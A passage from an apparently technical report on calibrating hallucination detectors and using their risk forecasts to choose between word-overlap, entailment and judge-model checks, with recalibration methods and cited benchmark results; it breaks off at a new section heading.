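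A forecast based only on the type of task does about as well as the probes, or better. Giving every RAGTruth answer the base rate for its task (question answering, summarising or writing text from structured data) yields an AUROC of about 0.73 over the pooled answers. The comparison is rough because the pool covers six models and each probe covers one. At H = 100 this forecast would also be useless for routing, because even the lowest of the three rates, 17.8%, is high enough to send an answer to the judge.

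Ranking this weak would save little even with perfect calibration. Suppose 17.8% of answers are ungrounded, H is 100, and the scores for grounded and ungrounded answers follow normal curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.67, the system could send about 28% of answers to the entailment model instead of the judge, cutting the average cost by 4% compared with judging every answer. With an AUROC of 0.86, the best SQuAD result, the saving would be about 19%.

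### Detectors that return a verdict with a probability

A *decision model* chooses from a fixed list of verdicts and returns a probability for each, without writing text. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five of them: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI, clef from Cloudflare, pplx from Perplexity and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. The researchers also asked GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model that generates text, for a verdict and its own probability estimates.

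The 9,852 test items come from six datasets and cover five kinds of error, including false statements, internal contradictions and ignored instructions. Only one kind matches "ungrounded" as used here, and the items that test for it are 2,675 RAGTruth answers. Of these, 35% contain a claim that the source contradicts or doesn't support.

| Detector | ECE | Median calibration slope | Verdicts given with at least 90% confidence | Share of all errors made at that confidence |
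|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, d1, pplx | 0.083–0.136 | 0.54–0.58 | – | 10–30% |
| clef | 0.083–0.136 | 0.96 | 25% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.187 | 0.44 | 65% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.157 | 0.36 | 88% | 69% |

The ECE column uses confidence in the chosen verdict, so it can hide errors in the risk itself. The calibration slope is more useful for routing. It comes from fitting

true log-odds = a + b × forecast log-odds

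where b is the slope. A slope of 1 means that the forecasts are spread out by the right amount, and a slope of 0.5 matches the earlier example of an overconfident forecaster with halved log-odds. The slope was below 1 in 21 of the 25 combinations of decision model and error type.

The next table shows the risks that three forecasts would imply at the reported median slopes if a were zero. The real value of a could raise or lower all of them.

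| Forecast risk | Slope 0.96 (clef) | Slope 0.56 (Jev, d1, pplx) | Slope 0.36 (GPT-6 Sol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 4.9% | 12.9% |
| 2% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 19.8% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 16.1% | 25.7% |

With the default menu at H = 100, a forecast of 0.5% leads to a word-overlap check. At a slope of 0.56, the entailment model would have been better, with a regret of 1.5 for using word overlap instead. At a slope of 0.36, the judge would have been better, and the regret is 4.4. For clef, the regret is about 0.03.

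Forecasts with a slope near 1 can still be too high or too low overall. On RAGTruth, clef gave a risk above 50% to only about 16% of the answers and missed 60% of the ungrounded ones.

Confidence still helps distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues found that, on RAGTruth, the decision models gave a correct verdict higher confidence than an incorrect one 74% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. Sending Jev the 20% of answers on which pplx was least confident raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%. They chose those answers by rank rather than by a common confidence threshold, because the same threshold would have selected very different shares of answers from different models.

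### Calibrated on average, wrong on each dataset

The choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variance in the decision models' overconfidence, and the choice of model accounted for 15%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14 percentage points for ignored instructions, 13 for internal contradictions and 7 for RAGTruth. Every decision model's accuracy at a given level of confidence also varied with the type of error. Most error types come from only one or two datasets, so the study can't fully separate the effect of error type from the effect of dataset.

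The RAGTruth average of 7 points includes one very poor result, GPT-6 Luna's gap of 31 points, so the other four must have averaged only about 1 point. That is a good result, although an average gap can be small when overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others.

The same cancellation can happen between datasets. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of misbehaviour, from unsupported claims to deception. It asked Jev whether the misbehaviour had occurred in each item and used the probability of "yes" as the forecast. ECE was 0.047 when the benchmarks were pooled, but the median across individual benchmarks was 0.168. Small samples would give even a perfectly calibrated detector a median of about 0.074, so they explain only part of the difference.

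If a detector's forecasts average 35% on each of two equally large datasets with true rates of 10% and 60%, they match the pooled rate of 35% but are 25 points off on each dataset. Across benchmarks, the median gap between Jev's average forecast and the true rate was 12.5 points. That figure covers all ten kinds of misbehaviour, not just groundedness.

Six of the benchmarks concern claims that a source doesn't support, and their base rates range from 10% to 94%. In three of the six, the label records whether a small model correctly judged a claim's support, not whether a model wrote an unsupported answer. Base rates differ even between versions of RAGTruth. The rate is about 35% for the original test answers, 53% for new answers that Guo and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B write and GPT-4o label, and 10% for a version with several turns of conversation.

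Base rates matter because a detector learns from its training data how common ungrounded answers are, as well as what they look like. If only the base rate differs in use, the correct odds are

true odds = forecast odds × (base-rate odds in use ÷ base-rate odds in training)

Suppose half the training answers are ungrounded, as often happens when researchers balance a dataset, but only 5% of the answers in use are. A forecast of 20% then corresponds to an actual risk of 1.3%. At H = 100, the system uses a judge when the entailment model would be enough, with a regret of 0.71. If instead 5% of the training answers and half the answers in use are ungrounded, a forecast of 2% corresponds to an actual risk of 28%. The system then uses the entailment model when it should use the judge, with a regret of 1.16.

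This formula assumes that ungrounded answers look the same in both settings, and that grounded answers do too. Jev's errors did not fit that assumption. Guo and colleagues tried a standard method that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled forecasts and adjusts every forecast to match. This made the verdicts worse. The F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from a median of 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690.

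Jev's forecasts ranked answers well within most benchmarks. When Guo and colleagues kept only the half of the verdicts with forecasts furthest from 50%, median accuracy rose from 79.3% to 93.3%. A forecast's distance from 50% is therefore useful for choosing which answers need a second check, but an error rate of about 7% among the confident verdicts is still high for an operator with thresholds below 1%.

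### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

GPT-6 Sol, pplx and Jev all had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6% on RAGTruth, but their errors were very different.

| Detector | Ungrounded answers missed | Grounded answers flagged | Share of all answers flagged | API cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clef | 60% | 3% | 16% | $0.41 |
| d1 | 41% | 7% | 25% | $0.07 |
| pplx | 31% | 3% | 26% | $0.03 |
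| Jev | 21% | 14% | 37% | $0.08 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6% | 29% | 52% | $4.10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 70% | 80% | $0.16 |

The share of answers each detector flags follows from its error rates and the 35% base rate of ungrounded answers. A detector that flags 80% of these answers greatly overestimates how common ungrounded answers are, and one that flags 16% greatly underestimates it.

Whether pplx or Sol is the better choice depends on the share of answers that are ungrounded. Sol catches 25.6 percentage points more of the ungrounded answers than pplx, but it also wrongly flags 25.6 points more of the grounded ones. Because these differences are equal, Sol is better, ignoring the price of the check, when the ungrounded share exceeds B/(B + H), where B is the loss from blocking a good answer and H is the loss from missing an ungrounded one. With B at 5 and H at 100, that threshold is 4.8%. At RAGTruth's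 base rate of 35%, the average loss per answer from misses and false alarms is about 3.0 with Sol and 11.2 with pplx. If only 2% of answers were ungrounded, it would be about 1.5 with Sol and 0.8 with pplx.

These error rates apply when the detector flags every answer with a forecast above 50%. An operator with these costs should withhold any answer with a risk above 4.8%. With pplx, a lower cut-off would catch more ungrounded answers and block more good ones, but the published rates don't show how many of each.

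### Repeated errors look certain

A *self-consistency* check compares several answers from the model to the same question and measures how much they disagree. It needs no source documents, and it works when a model that lacks the right answer makes up a different one each time. It fails when the model repeats the same mistake, such as giving the same wrong date in every answer, because the disagreement score is then zero.

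*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared self-consistency with five other checks on 600 answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each. The self-consistency score was one minus the average overlap between the claims in five sampled answers. Most scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, but 39% to 69% of the answers in that range were hallucinated. The labels record whether answers were correct, not whether a source supported them.

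| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model rates its own claims | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Self-consistency | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Entailment model | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Judge model | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval followed by entailment | 0.454 | 0.510 |

The method that ranks answers best has one of the worst expected calibration errors (ECEs). Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the groups, has by far the best ECE but ranks answers little better than chance. Its original scores were higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones. Cherif attributes this to small models' tendency to repeat common misconceptions when they are wrong but vary their wording when they are right.

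For the methods in the last three rows, Cherif replaced each score with one minus the score because the originals appeared to be reversed. Cherif states that this doesn't affect calibration, but it must, because it changes a forecast of 94% to 6%. Cherif also used the labels to decide whether to reverse the scores, so the ECE of 0.083 doesn't describe a forecast that an operator could use without labelled answers.

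Unlike self-consistency, the entailment model overestimated risk. Its risk scores averaged about 0.9, and 74% were above 0.9, although only about 57% of the answers were hallucinated. Cherif attributes this to entailment models scoring fluent text highly, but high entailment scores would have lowered the risk scores. A likelier cause is that two of the three question sets, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, have no source passages that could entail an answer.

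Differences in base rates dominate all these results. The models got 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, 74% of the Natural Questions and 2.5% of the ARC-Challenge questions. A forecast that gave each answer the error rate of its question set would have an AUROC of about 0.91 on these 600 answers, compared with 0.688 for the best method. Estimating the three rates would require labels, but not many. An operator whose products have error rates that differ this much should record the base rate for each before paying for several samples per answer.

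At H = 100, the self-consistency pattern can lead directly to the wrong guard action. Suppose a system treats a score of 0.10 as a 10% risk. It then chooses the entailment model. If the real risk is 39%, that choice has an expected cost of 4.10, compared with 2.17 for the judge, so the regret is 1.93. If the real risk is 69%, the regret is 4.03. Scores between 0.114 and 0.20 are just as badly calibrated but cause no regret, because they already lead to the judge. (The example applies the default catch rates to errors of fact, which a check against passages may not catch as often.)

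Cherif also proposes a router that uses a risk forecast to choose among checks. It sends 40% of answers to the entailment model, 25% to self-consistency and 35% to self-rating, which reduces the average number of extra model runs from five to three. The reported AUROC of about 0.634 is the average of the three methods' AUROCs, weighted by those shares. It would be the same if the router assigned answers at random in those shares, so it doesn't test the risk forecast.

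### Stated probabilities cluster near certainty

GPT-6 Sol wrote its probabilities in its reply, whereas the decision models' interfaces returned theirs directly. Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. They were wrong roughly four-fifths as often as its verdicts overall, so a stated confidence of 90% or more does little to help an operator decide which answers need another check.

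GPT-6 Luna, a decision model that returns probabilities through an interface instead of writing them as text, was also overconfident. It gave at least 90% confidence to 65% of its verdicts but was right on only 77% of those. Probabilities returned this way need testing as much as written ones.

A coarse rating scale also limits which checks the system can choose. In HalluScan's self-rating method, the model marks each claim out of ten, and the risk is 1 − (average mark / 10). For an answer with one claim, the lowest possible risks are 0%, 10% and 20%. At H = 100, the system releases the answer unchecked at 0%, uses the entailment model at 10% and uses the judge at 20%. It can never choose word overlap for such an answer, and raising the mark from nine to ten means the answer isn't checked.

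### From benchmarks to live traffic

The results above show that overconfidence is common and varies between datasets. Because they all come from existing benchmark items, they don't show how large it will be on a particular operator's traffic.

One reason is that the answers mostly come from small or old models. RAGTruth uses answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. The balanced accuracy of pplx was 85% on the Llama-2 and Mistral answers but only 54%, close to guessing, on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-6 Sol stayed near 80% on all of them. The overall tie between pplx and Sol therefore depends on the mix of models that wrote the answers, and it is unlikely to hold for an operator using a strong model.

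Errors in a benchmark may also be easier to find than those in practice. On RAGTruth, pplx caught 96% of the answers with at least three unsupported passages but 57% of those with only one. It caught 71% of answers containing at least one obvious error and 42% of those with only subtle ones. A better generator or an earlier check may leave mostly single, subtle errors, which pplx would miss more often than its overall detection rate suggests.

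Another difficulty is that results on artificial errors can depend heavily on how the errors were made. In ContraDoc, one of the datasets for internal contradictions, researchers deliberately altered documents to introduce the contradictions. pplx caught 91% of them when the researchers had inserted a contradictory sentence, but only 32% when they had replaced an existing sentence.

Benchmarks also give little information about the lowest forecasts, where a guard menu has most of its thresholds. Both the decision-model comparison and HalluScan computed ECE with ten bins, which are too wide to separate forecasts on either side of the two lowest thresholds at H = 100. The decision-model comparison also sorted answers by confidence in the verdict, so its top bin mixes answers with the lowest and highest forecast risks.

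## Recalibrating the forecast

When an audit shows that forecasts don't match outcomes, the operator can correct the forecasts without changing the detector. *Recalibration* uses labelled answers to fit a map from raw forecasts to observed rates. The system then applies the map to each new forecast before comparing it with the thresholds. Moving the thresholds instead can work just as well for a single menu, but correcting the forecasts is more convenient when H differs by request or prices change, because the same map works for every menu.

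### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, also called logistic calibration, fits a straight line to the log-odds:

corrected log-odds = a + b × raw log-odds

This equation also defined the calibration slope earlier, and the usual fit picks the a and b that make the labels most probable. The slope b corrects forecasts that are too extreme or too close to the average, and the intercept a corrects forecasts that are too high or too low overall. When b is 1, the map is the base-rate correction from the previous section. For example, if half the answers in a detector's training data are ungrounded but only 5% are where it is used, a should be −2.94.

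In the audit of 3,500 answers, fitting the line to the mean forecast and the count of ungrounded answers in each range gives a = −0.91 and b = 0.60. Forecasts of 0.3%, 4% and 40% become 1.2%, 5.6% and 24%, fairly close to the observed 1.5%, 4.5% and 25%, and all three now lead to the best action. Applied to raw forecasts, the entailment threshold falls from 0.54% to about 0.08%, and the judge's threshold rises from 11.4% to about 13%.

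The lower of these figures is doubtful. A raw forecast of 0.08% becomes 0.54%, with a 95% interval of about 0.36% to 0.82%, but the interval is this narrow only because the method assumes the line stays straight. Of the 200 ungrounded answers that determine the line, 125 come from the judge's range. If the detector sometimes gives a very safe score to a copied sentence that has one wrong number, the real risk may level off at 1% while the line keeps falling.

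Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it needs fewer labels than the more flexible methods, but a tenth of the audit's labels would still be too few. With 350 answers, 20 of them ungrounded, the corrected value of a 0.3% forecast could be from about 0.4% to 3.3%, a range that includes the entailment threshold.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number:

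corrected log-odds = raw log-odds / T

A temperature T above 1 pulls every forecast toward 50%, and a T below 1 pushes it away. (This temperature is unrelated to the sampling temperature mentioned earlier.) The method is Platt scaling with the intercept a fixed at zero. A T of 2 exactly corrects the earlier forecaster's error, where the true log-odds were half the forecast log-odds.

Temperature scaling can't move a forecast across 50%. If a model's confidence is always above 50% but its accuracy is below 50%, temperature scaling therefore can't reduce ECE below the difference between 50% and the accuracy. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven small models to answer multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks and state their confidence, then fitted each recalibration map on 200 labelled questions per benchmark.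 The limit applied to eight of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark. For Gemma3-1B on school science questions, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

Director-AI's forecaster would have the same problem. Its forecasts average 43% for well-specified prompts and 67% for vague or unsupported ones. A temperature low enough to reduce the first average to 2% would raise the second to more than 99.99%.

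The same temperature also applies to every forecast, so labels on risky answers can determine the correction for the safest ones. The best temperature varies by task as well. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen's best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on questions designed to invite common misconceptions. A temperature of 0.97 changes a stated risk of 1% to 0.9%, while 8.94 changes it to 37%.

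### Histogram binning

Histogram binning sorts the labelled answers into bins by raw forecast and replaces every forecast in a bin with the bin's observed rate. It can correct any shape of error, including a calibration curve that falls, but it can't distinguish between answers in the same bin. With ten equal-width bins, every answer with a forecast below 10% gets the same corrected forecast and therefore the same guard action. A guard menu needs narrow bins around its thresholds, and each bin needs enough labelled answers.

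A bin with no ungrounded answers gets a forecast of zero, so the system releases its answers unchecked whatever H is. Adding one imaginary grounded answer and one imaginary ungrounded answer to each bin prevents this. A bin of 300 grounded answers then gets a forecast of 1/302, or 0.33%, so the system checks its answers using word overlap. At H = 100, the bin would need about 5,500 grounded answers for its forecast to fall below the release threshold.

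### Isotonic regression

The rising step function from isotonic regression, used earlier to plot the calibration curve, can also be the correction map. Working with bins instead of single answers makes the arithmetic shorter. Suppose an operator sorts 2,000 labelled answers by forecast into five equal bins, whose observed rates are 0.01, 0.04, 0.03, 0.15 and 0.40. The only fall is from 0.04 to 0.03. The bins are the same size, so the method replaces both rates with their average, 0.035. The sequence becomes 0.01, 0.035, 0.035, 0.15, 0.40, which never falls, so the procedure stops.

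With the default menu at H = 100 and the raw forecasts below, two of the five actions change:

| Raw forecast | Observed rate | Corrected forecast | Action before | Action after | Saving per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1% | 1% | Word overlap | Entailment | 0.16 |
| 2% | 4% | 3.5% | Entailment | Entailment | 0 |
| 15% | 3% | 3.5% | Judge model | Entailment | 0.56 |
| 30% | 15% | 15% | Judge model | Judge model | 0 |
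| 60% | 40% | 40% | Judge model | Judge model | 0 |

The average cost falls from 1.15 to 1.01 per answer. The largest correction, from 60% to 40%, saves nothing.

The change in the first row rests on only four ungrounded answers out of 400, so the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 2.5%. Switching to entailment is still sensible because it would raise the cost by only 0.05 at the bottom of that interval and lower it by 0.69 at the top. The two bins that isotonic regression averaged had 16 and 12 ungrounded answers, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the fall were real, the averaging would hide it.

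The averaging also removes distinctions between answers. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and sometimes to one. The zeros at the low end of the curve cause the same problem as a bin with no ungrounded answers, and adding the imaginary answers helps here too.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives 200 labels as the minimum for isotonic regression, which is far too few for low thresholds. At a base rate of 2%, 200 labels include about four ungrounded answers. Even if all 200 answers had very low forecasts and were grounded, the risk could still be as high as 1.5%.

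### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice for each new answer. The first fit adds the answer to the labelled set as grounded, and the second adds it as ungrounded. The fitted values at the answer's raw score are p0 and p1. If new answers come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, whichever value matches the answer's real label is calibrated. The system doesn't know that label, so it has to combine the two, commonly with

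p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1)

Suppose the 300 labelled answers with the lowest forecasts are all grounded, and a new answer has a lower forecast than any of them. Adding it as grounded gives a p0 of 0. Adding it as ungrounded puts a 1 in front of 300 zeros, which the method averages to 1/301. The combined forecast is about 0.33%, so the system uses word overlap. If the new answer falls in the middle of the 300, only 150 zeros follow the 1. The combined forecast is about 0.66%, so the system uses entailment. Ordinary isotonic regression would give zero in both cases, and the system would release both answers.

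Like isotonic regression, the method can repair any error that preserves the ranking, and it needs similar numbers of labels. Its advantage is that the gap between p0 and p1 shows where labels are scarce. If both values lead to the same action, that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. The method requires two fits per answer, but software can avoid repeating them by computing the pairs for all possible scores in advance.

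### Choosing a map when ungrounded answers are scarce

The number of ungrounded answers in the sample limits the choice of recalibration method more than the total number of labels does. A few dozen ungrounded answers can usually support nothing more complex than Platt scaling. With several hundred, isotonic regression and Venn-Abers prediction become good options, provided that enough labels lie near the thresholds. Histogram binning needs more labels, so it is useful mainly when the calibration curve falls over part of its range.

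For database queries that a cheap model answers and an expensive one checks, *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) fits a smooth curve to the log-odds, with a penalty for bending. The curve can follow errors that a straight line misses, and the penalty reduces the overfitting that occurs with isotonic regression when labels are scarce. Near zero, though, the curve still depends on the method's assumptions about its shape.

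### Keeping training, fitting and testing apart

A detector is usually more accurate on its training answers than on new ones, so a map fitted on the training answers will correct too little. Suppose 0.1% of the training answers with a forecast of 0.1% are ungrounded. The map then leaves that forecast at 0.1%. If the rate among new answers with the same forecast is 3.1%, those answers are checked with word overlap when entailment would be the better choice, with a regret of 0.88 per answer at H = 100.

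Setting aside separate labels for the map avoids this leak but leaves fewer for training. Goswami and Kurra (2025), in *HALT-RAG*, use every label for both purposes. Their detector is a small classifier that takes in the outputs of two entailment models and simple text measures such as word overlap. They split the labelled answers into five parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other four. They then fit the calibration map to these *out-of-fold* scores, using Platt scaling for question answering and isotonic regression for summaries and dialogue.

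The reported ECEs are very low: 0.005 for question answering, 0.011 for summaries and 0.013 for dialogue. But Goswami and Kurra fit the map and report their results on the same out-of-fold predictions. This keeps the classifier's training data out of the map, but it doesn't test the map on new answers. An isotonic map always has an ECE of zero on the answers used to fit it, because each step equals the observed rate there. The slightly higher figures for summaries and dialogue suggest that some detail of the calculation differed. *UCCI* (2026) has a similar weakness. It reports an ECE of 0.03 for isotonic regression and 0.08 for temperature scaling, but it compares them on the calibration set, which favours the more flexible map.

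A second round of cross-validation fixes the problem. The operator fits the map on the out-of-fold scores from four parts, applies it to the fifth, and computes the menu's cost there. Answers from the same source text should again stay in the same part. The final detector trains on all five parts, so its scores may differ slightly from the scores used to fit the map. The operator can use a small sample of fresh labels to check that the map still fits.

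HALT-RAG's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half its test answers contain hallucinations, so its probabilities would be much too high for a product where only 5% of answers contain them. Withholding the least confident tenth of summary verdicts raised precision from 0.712 to 0.798, but that gain depends on how the scores rank the verdicts, so uncalibrated scores could also produce it.

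### Lower calibration error does not always mean lower cost

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested 18 guardrail models on 10 benchmarks for detecting harmful content, which is a different task from finding unsupported claims. ECE ranged from 6% to 28% before correction. Isotonic regression, Platt scaling and temperature scaling brought it below 2.5% in most cases.

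The paper also describes a cascade in which a model with two billion parameters passes uncertain inputs to one with eight billion. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of the larger model's, and its inference cost was 55% lower. If the smaller model costs a quarter as much to run, that saving means about 20% of inputs reached the larger one.

A cascade can save this much without calibration. Rokon, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRelAnnotator*, used three models of increasing size to judge how well advertised products match shoppers' searches. Their uncalibrated cascade already cost half as much as running the largest model on everything, and it was 88.2% accurate, compared with 88.9% for the largest model alone.

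| Calibration method | ECE | Cascade accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 88.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.040 | 88.5% |
| Platt scaling | 0.027 | 88.5% |
| Histogram binning | 0.010 | 88.5% |
| Isotonic regression, one map | 0.012 | 88.5% |
| Isotonic regression, one map per predicted class | 0.017 | 89.1% |

Histogram binning had a quarter of temperature scaling's ECE but the same cascade accuracy. Fitting a separate map for each predicted class gave the best accuracy, even though two simpler methods had lower ECEs. Rokon and colleagues had 50,000 labels for calibration, far more than most operators will have.

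Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, found a much less reliable benefit. Their classifiers predict whether the Columbia River is above 18°C on a given day, a temperature that can harm salmon, and the system either accepts the prediction or asks an expert. The penalty is 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for asking the expert. If the expert is always right, the system should ask about a day predicted to be safe when the chance of error exceeds 1%, and about a day predicted to be warm when it exceeds 33%.

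Yu and colleagues applied a Platt-style correction that took the predicted label into account. For 6 of 12 classifiers, it gave a lower deferral cost than Chow's rule with raw confidence. A second recalibrator, which used six groups of uncertainty signals, also beat the raw rule on 6 of 12. The classifiers' ECE correlated at only 0.011 with the cost difference between the two recalibrators, so ECE did not help in choosing between them.

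Classifiers with higher expected calibration error tended to gain more from the second recalibrator over raw confidence, but the correlation was weak (0.278 across 13 classifiers). For a classifier that Yu and colleagues had deliberately made overconfident, the second recalibrator cut the daily cost from 1.478 to 0.566. For their main classifier, which was already well calibrated, it raised the daily cost from 0.416 to 0.567. It ranked the main classifier's errors slightly better than raw confidence did, but it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%.

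The harm-detection and river results are compatible. ECE averages errors over the whole range of forecasts, and the cascade's accuracy counts every mistake equally. In the river results, much of the cost depends on whether an estimate is above or below 1%. Suppose the true risk on a day predicted to be safe is 0.8%, and recalibration changes the forecast from 0.8% to 1.2%. The error is only 0.4 percentage points, but the system now reviews the prediction at a cost of 1, when accepting it would have had an expected cost of 0.8.

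Yu and colleagues also had few labels near that threshold. The recalibrators' data covered 1,195 days with an error rate of 8.2%, or about 98 errors, and the researchers acknowledge that they would need a longer record to resolve risks around 1%. A map fitted on so few errors can still correct a severe bias, but it may add more error than it removes when the forecasts are already good. A guard menu with a high H resembles the river task more than the harm-detection cascade, because its thresholds are near or below 1% and few ungrounded answers have such low forecasts.

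The benefit of recalibration also depends on how the system sets its thresholds. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) tested rules for intervening when a language-model agent seems likely to fail. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. The researchers reselected thresholds on validation data after each correction, and because Platt scaling kept the scores in the same order, the same set of decisions remained available. On another score, isotonic regression created ties and raised regret from 0.358 to 0.462. Platt scaling can therefore help when thresholds come from a cost formula, but it adds little when the operator tunes a cutoff on labelled outcomes.

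### Multicalibration

A single recalibration map can be right on average but wrong for particular kinds of answer. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that the most effective correction for harm detectors differed between users' prompts and models' responses. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested a harm detector on kinds of input absent from its training data, such as records of agents' actions from an outside benchmark. Its ECE was 25 to 38 percentage points without calibration and still 12 to 22 points after temperature scaling.

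Fitting a separate map for each type of answer is simple when the types don't overlap. But an answer can be about a contract, in German and for a new customer all at once, and a separate map for every combination would soon run out of labels. *Multicalibration* requires forecasts to be calibrated within each group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, use a procedure that corrects the forecasts one piece at a time:

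1. For each group and each forecast value, compare the forecast with the observed rate.
2. Square the gap and multiply it by the share of all answers that have that value and belong to that group.
3. Find the combination with the largest result, and replace its forecast with its observed rate.
4. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is below a chosen limit.

Each replacement lowers the Brier score on the labelled answers by the amount calculated in step 2.

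Suppose 1,000 answers each have a forecast of 4%, and 40 of them are ungrounded, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated overall. The operator lists two groups, contracts and German documents.

| Type of answer | Answers | Ungrounded | Start | After 1st change | After 2nd | After 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German contracts | 100 | 20 | 4% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Other German documents | 200 | 10 | 4% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
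| Other contracts | 300 | 6 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Everything else | 400 | 4 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The observed rate is 10% for German documents and 6.5% for contracts. German documents have the larger weighted gap, so their forecast changes first. Contracts that now have a forecast of 10% have an observed rate of 20%, so their forecast changes next. The other German documents have an observed rate of 5%, so their forecast changes third.

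At H = 100, the second change sends German contracts to the judge instead of the entailment model and saves 0.60 on each. The procedure found these contracts through the overlap, although the operator never listed them as a group. A search for immediate savings in the menu's cost would have missed them, because neither 6.5% nor 10% changes the action.

The 400 answers in neither group keep a forecast of 4%, although only 1% are ungrounded, because forecasts are replaced only within groups. Adding a group that contains every answer would correct most of this error. However, Fedorova and colleagues construct a case in which an extra group makes the final forecasts worse, because an early replacement gives the same forecast to answers with very different risks.

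### Grouping answers by topic and reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The questions came from four benchmarks and had no supporting documents, so the forecasts concern whether answers are correct rather than whether a source supports them. The raw score was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct.

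They clustered each benchmark's questions into 27 to 42 topic groups. For the reasoning groups, a larger model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each reasoning trace, such as whether it included expressions of uncertainty, self-corrections or serious consideration of two different answers.

Topic groups alone hid large errors. Among computer-security answers with a topic-corrected confidence of 70% to 80%, 74.7% were correct, close to the average confidence of 76.1%. But when the trace had treated several answers as plausible, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. This is the grouping loss described earlier. It comes from only about 87 answers, but the same benefit from reasoning groups appeared in the Brier scores on all four benchmarks:

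| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One histogram map for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning groups to topic groups reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. The single histogram map accounted for 65% to 86% of the total improvement, so an operator with few labels should start there.

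Calibration within topics remained rough. With both kinds of group, the average squared error within topics corresponds to a typical gap of 10 to 12 percentage points. In PopQA's worst topic, the gap fell from about 66 points with one map to about 31. Random variation in small topics accounts for some of the error. Even so, these results don't show that the method can place forecasts on the correct side of a 0.54% threshold.

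Forming the reasoning groups also takes compute. The main experiment used a model with 31 billion parameters to read the trace behind every answer, which could take as much compute as running the judge, the step the forecast is meant to avoid. A labelling model with four billion parameters gave smaller gains. Fedorova and colleagues also tried groups based on the length of the trace and on how often it used hedging, contrasting or tentative phrases. These groups need no extra model, and adding them to the topic groups still improved the Brier score on all four benchmarks.

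The main obstacle for a guard menu is the number of labels it needs. Showing that a risk is below 0.54% takes about 556 labels, and every group would now need that many. With MMLU's 39 topics and an average of 1.52 topics per question, the lowest forecast band alone would need at least 14,000 labels. An operator should therefore begin with a few broad groups whose base rates clearly differ, such as task types or languages, and add others when an audit finds an error large enough to change an action.

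Corrections fitted on one kind of traffic can also make forecasts worse on another. Fedorova and colleagues applied each benchmark's corrections to the other three. Corrections with both kinds of group beat the raw scores in 11 of the 12 transfers and beat corrections with topic groups alone in all 12. They did worse than the raw scores only when transferred from PopQA, where the model answered 21% of questions correctly, to MMLU, where it answered 83% correctly. That transfer raised the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.269, while corrections fitted on MMLU's own labels lowered it to 0.112.

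## Setting the threshold from labelled outcomes

An operator with labelled answers can choose the cut-off on the raw score, without correcting the forecasts first. The score doesn't have to be a probability, so the method also works with a word-overlap count or any other number that tends to rise with risk. The operator picks either the cut-off with the lowest loss or the most permissive one that keeps errors below an agreed rate.

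### Finding the cheapest cut-off

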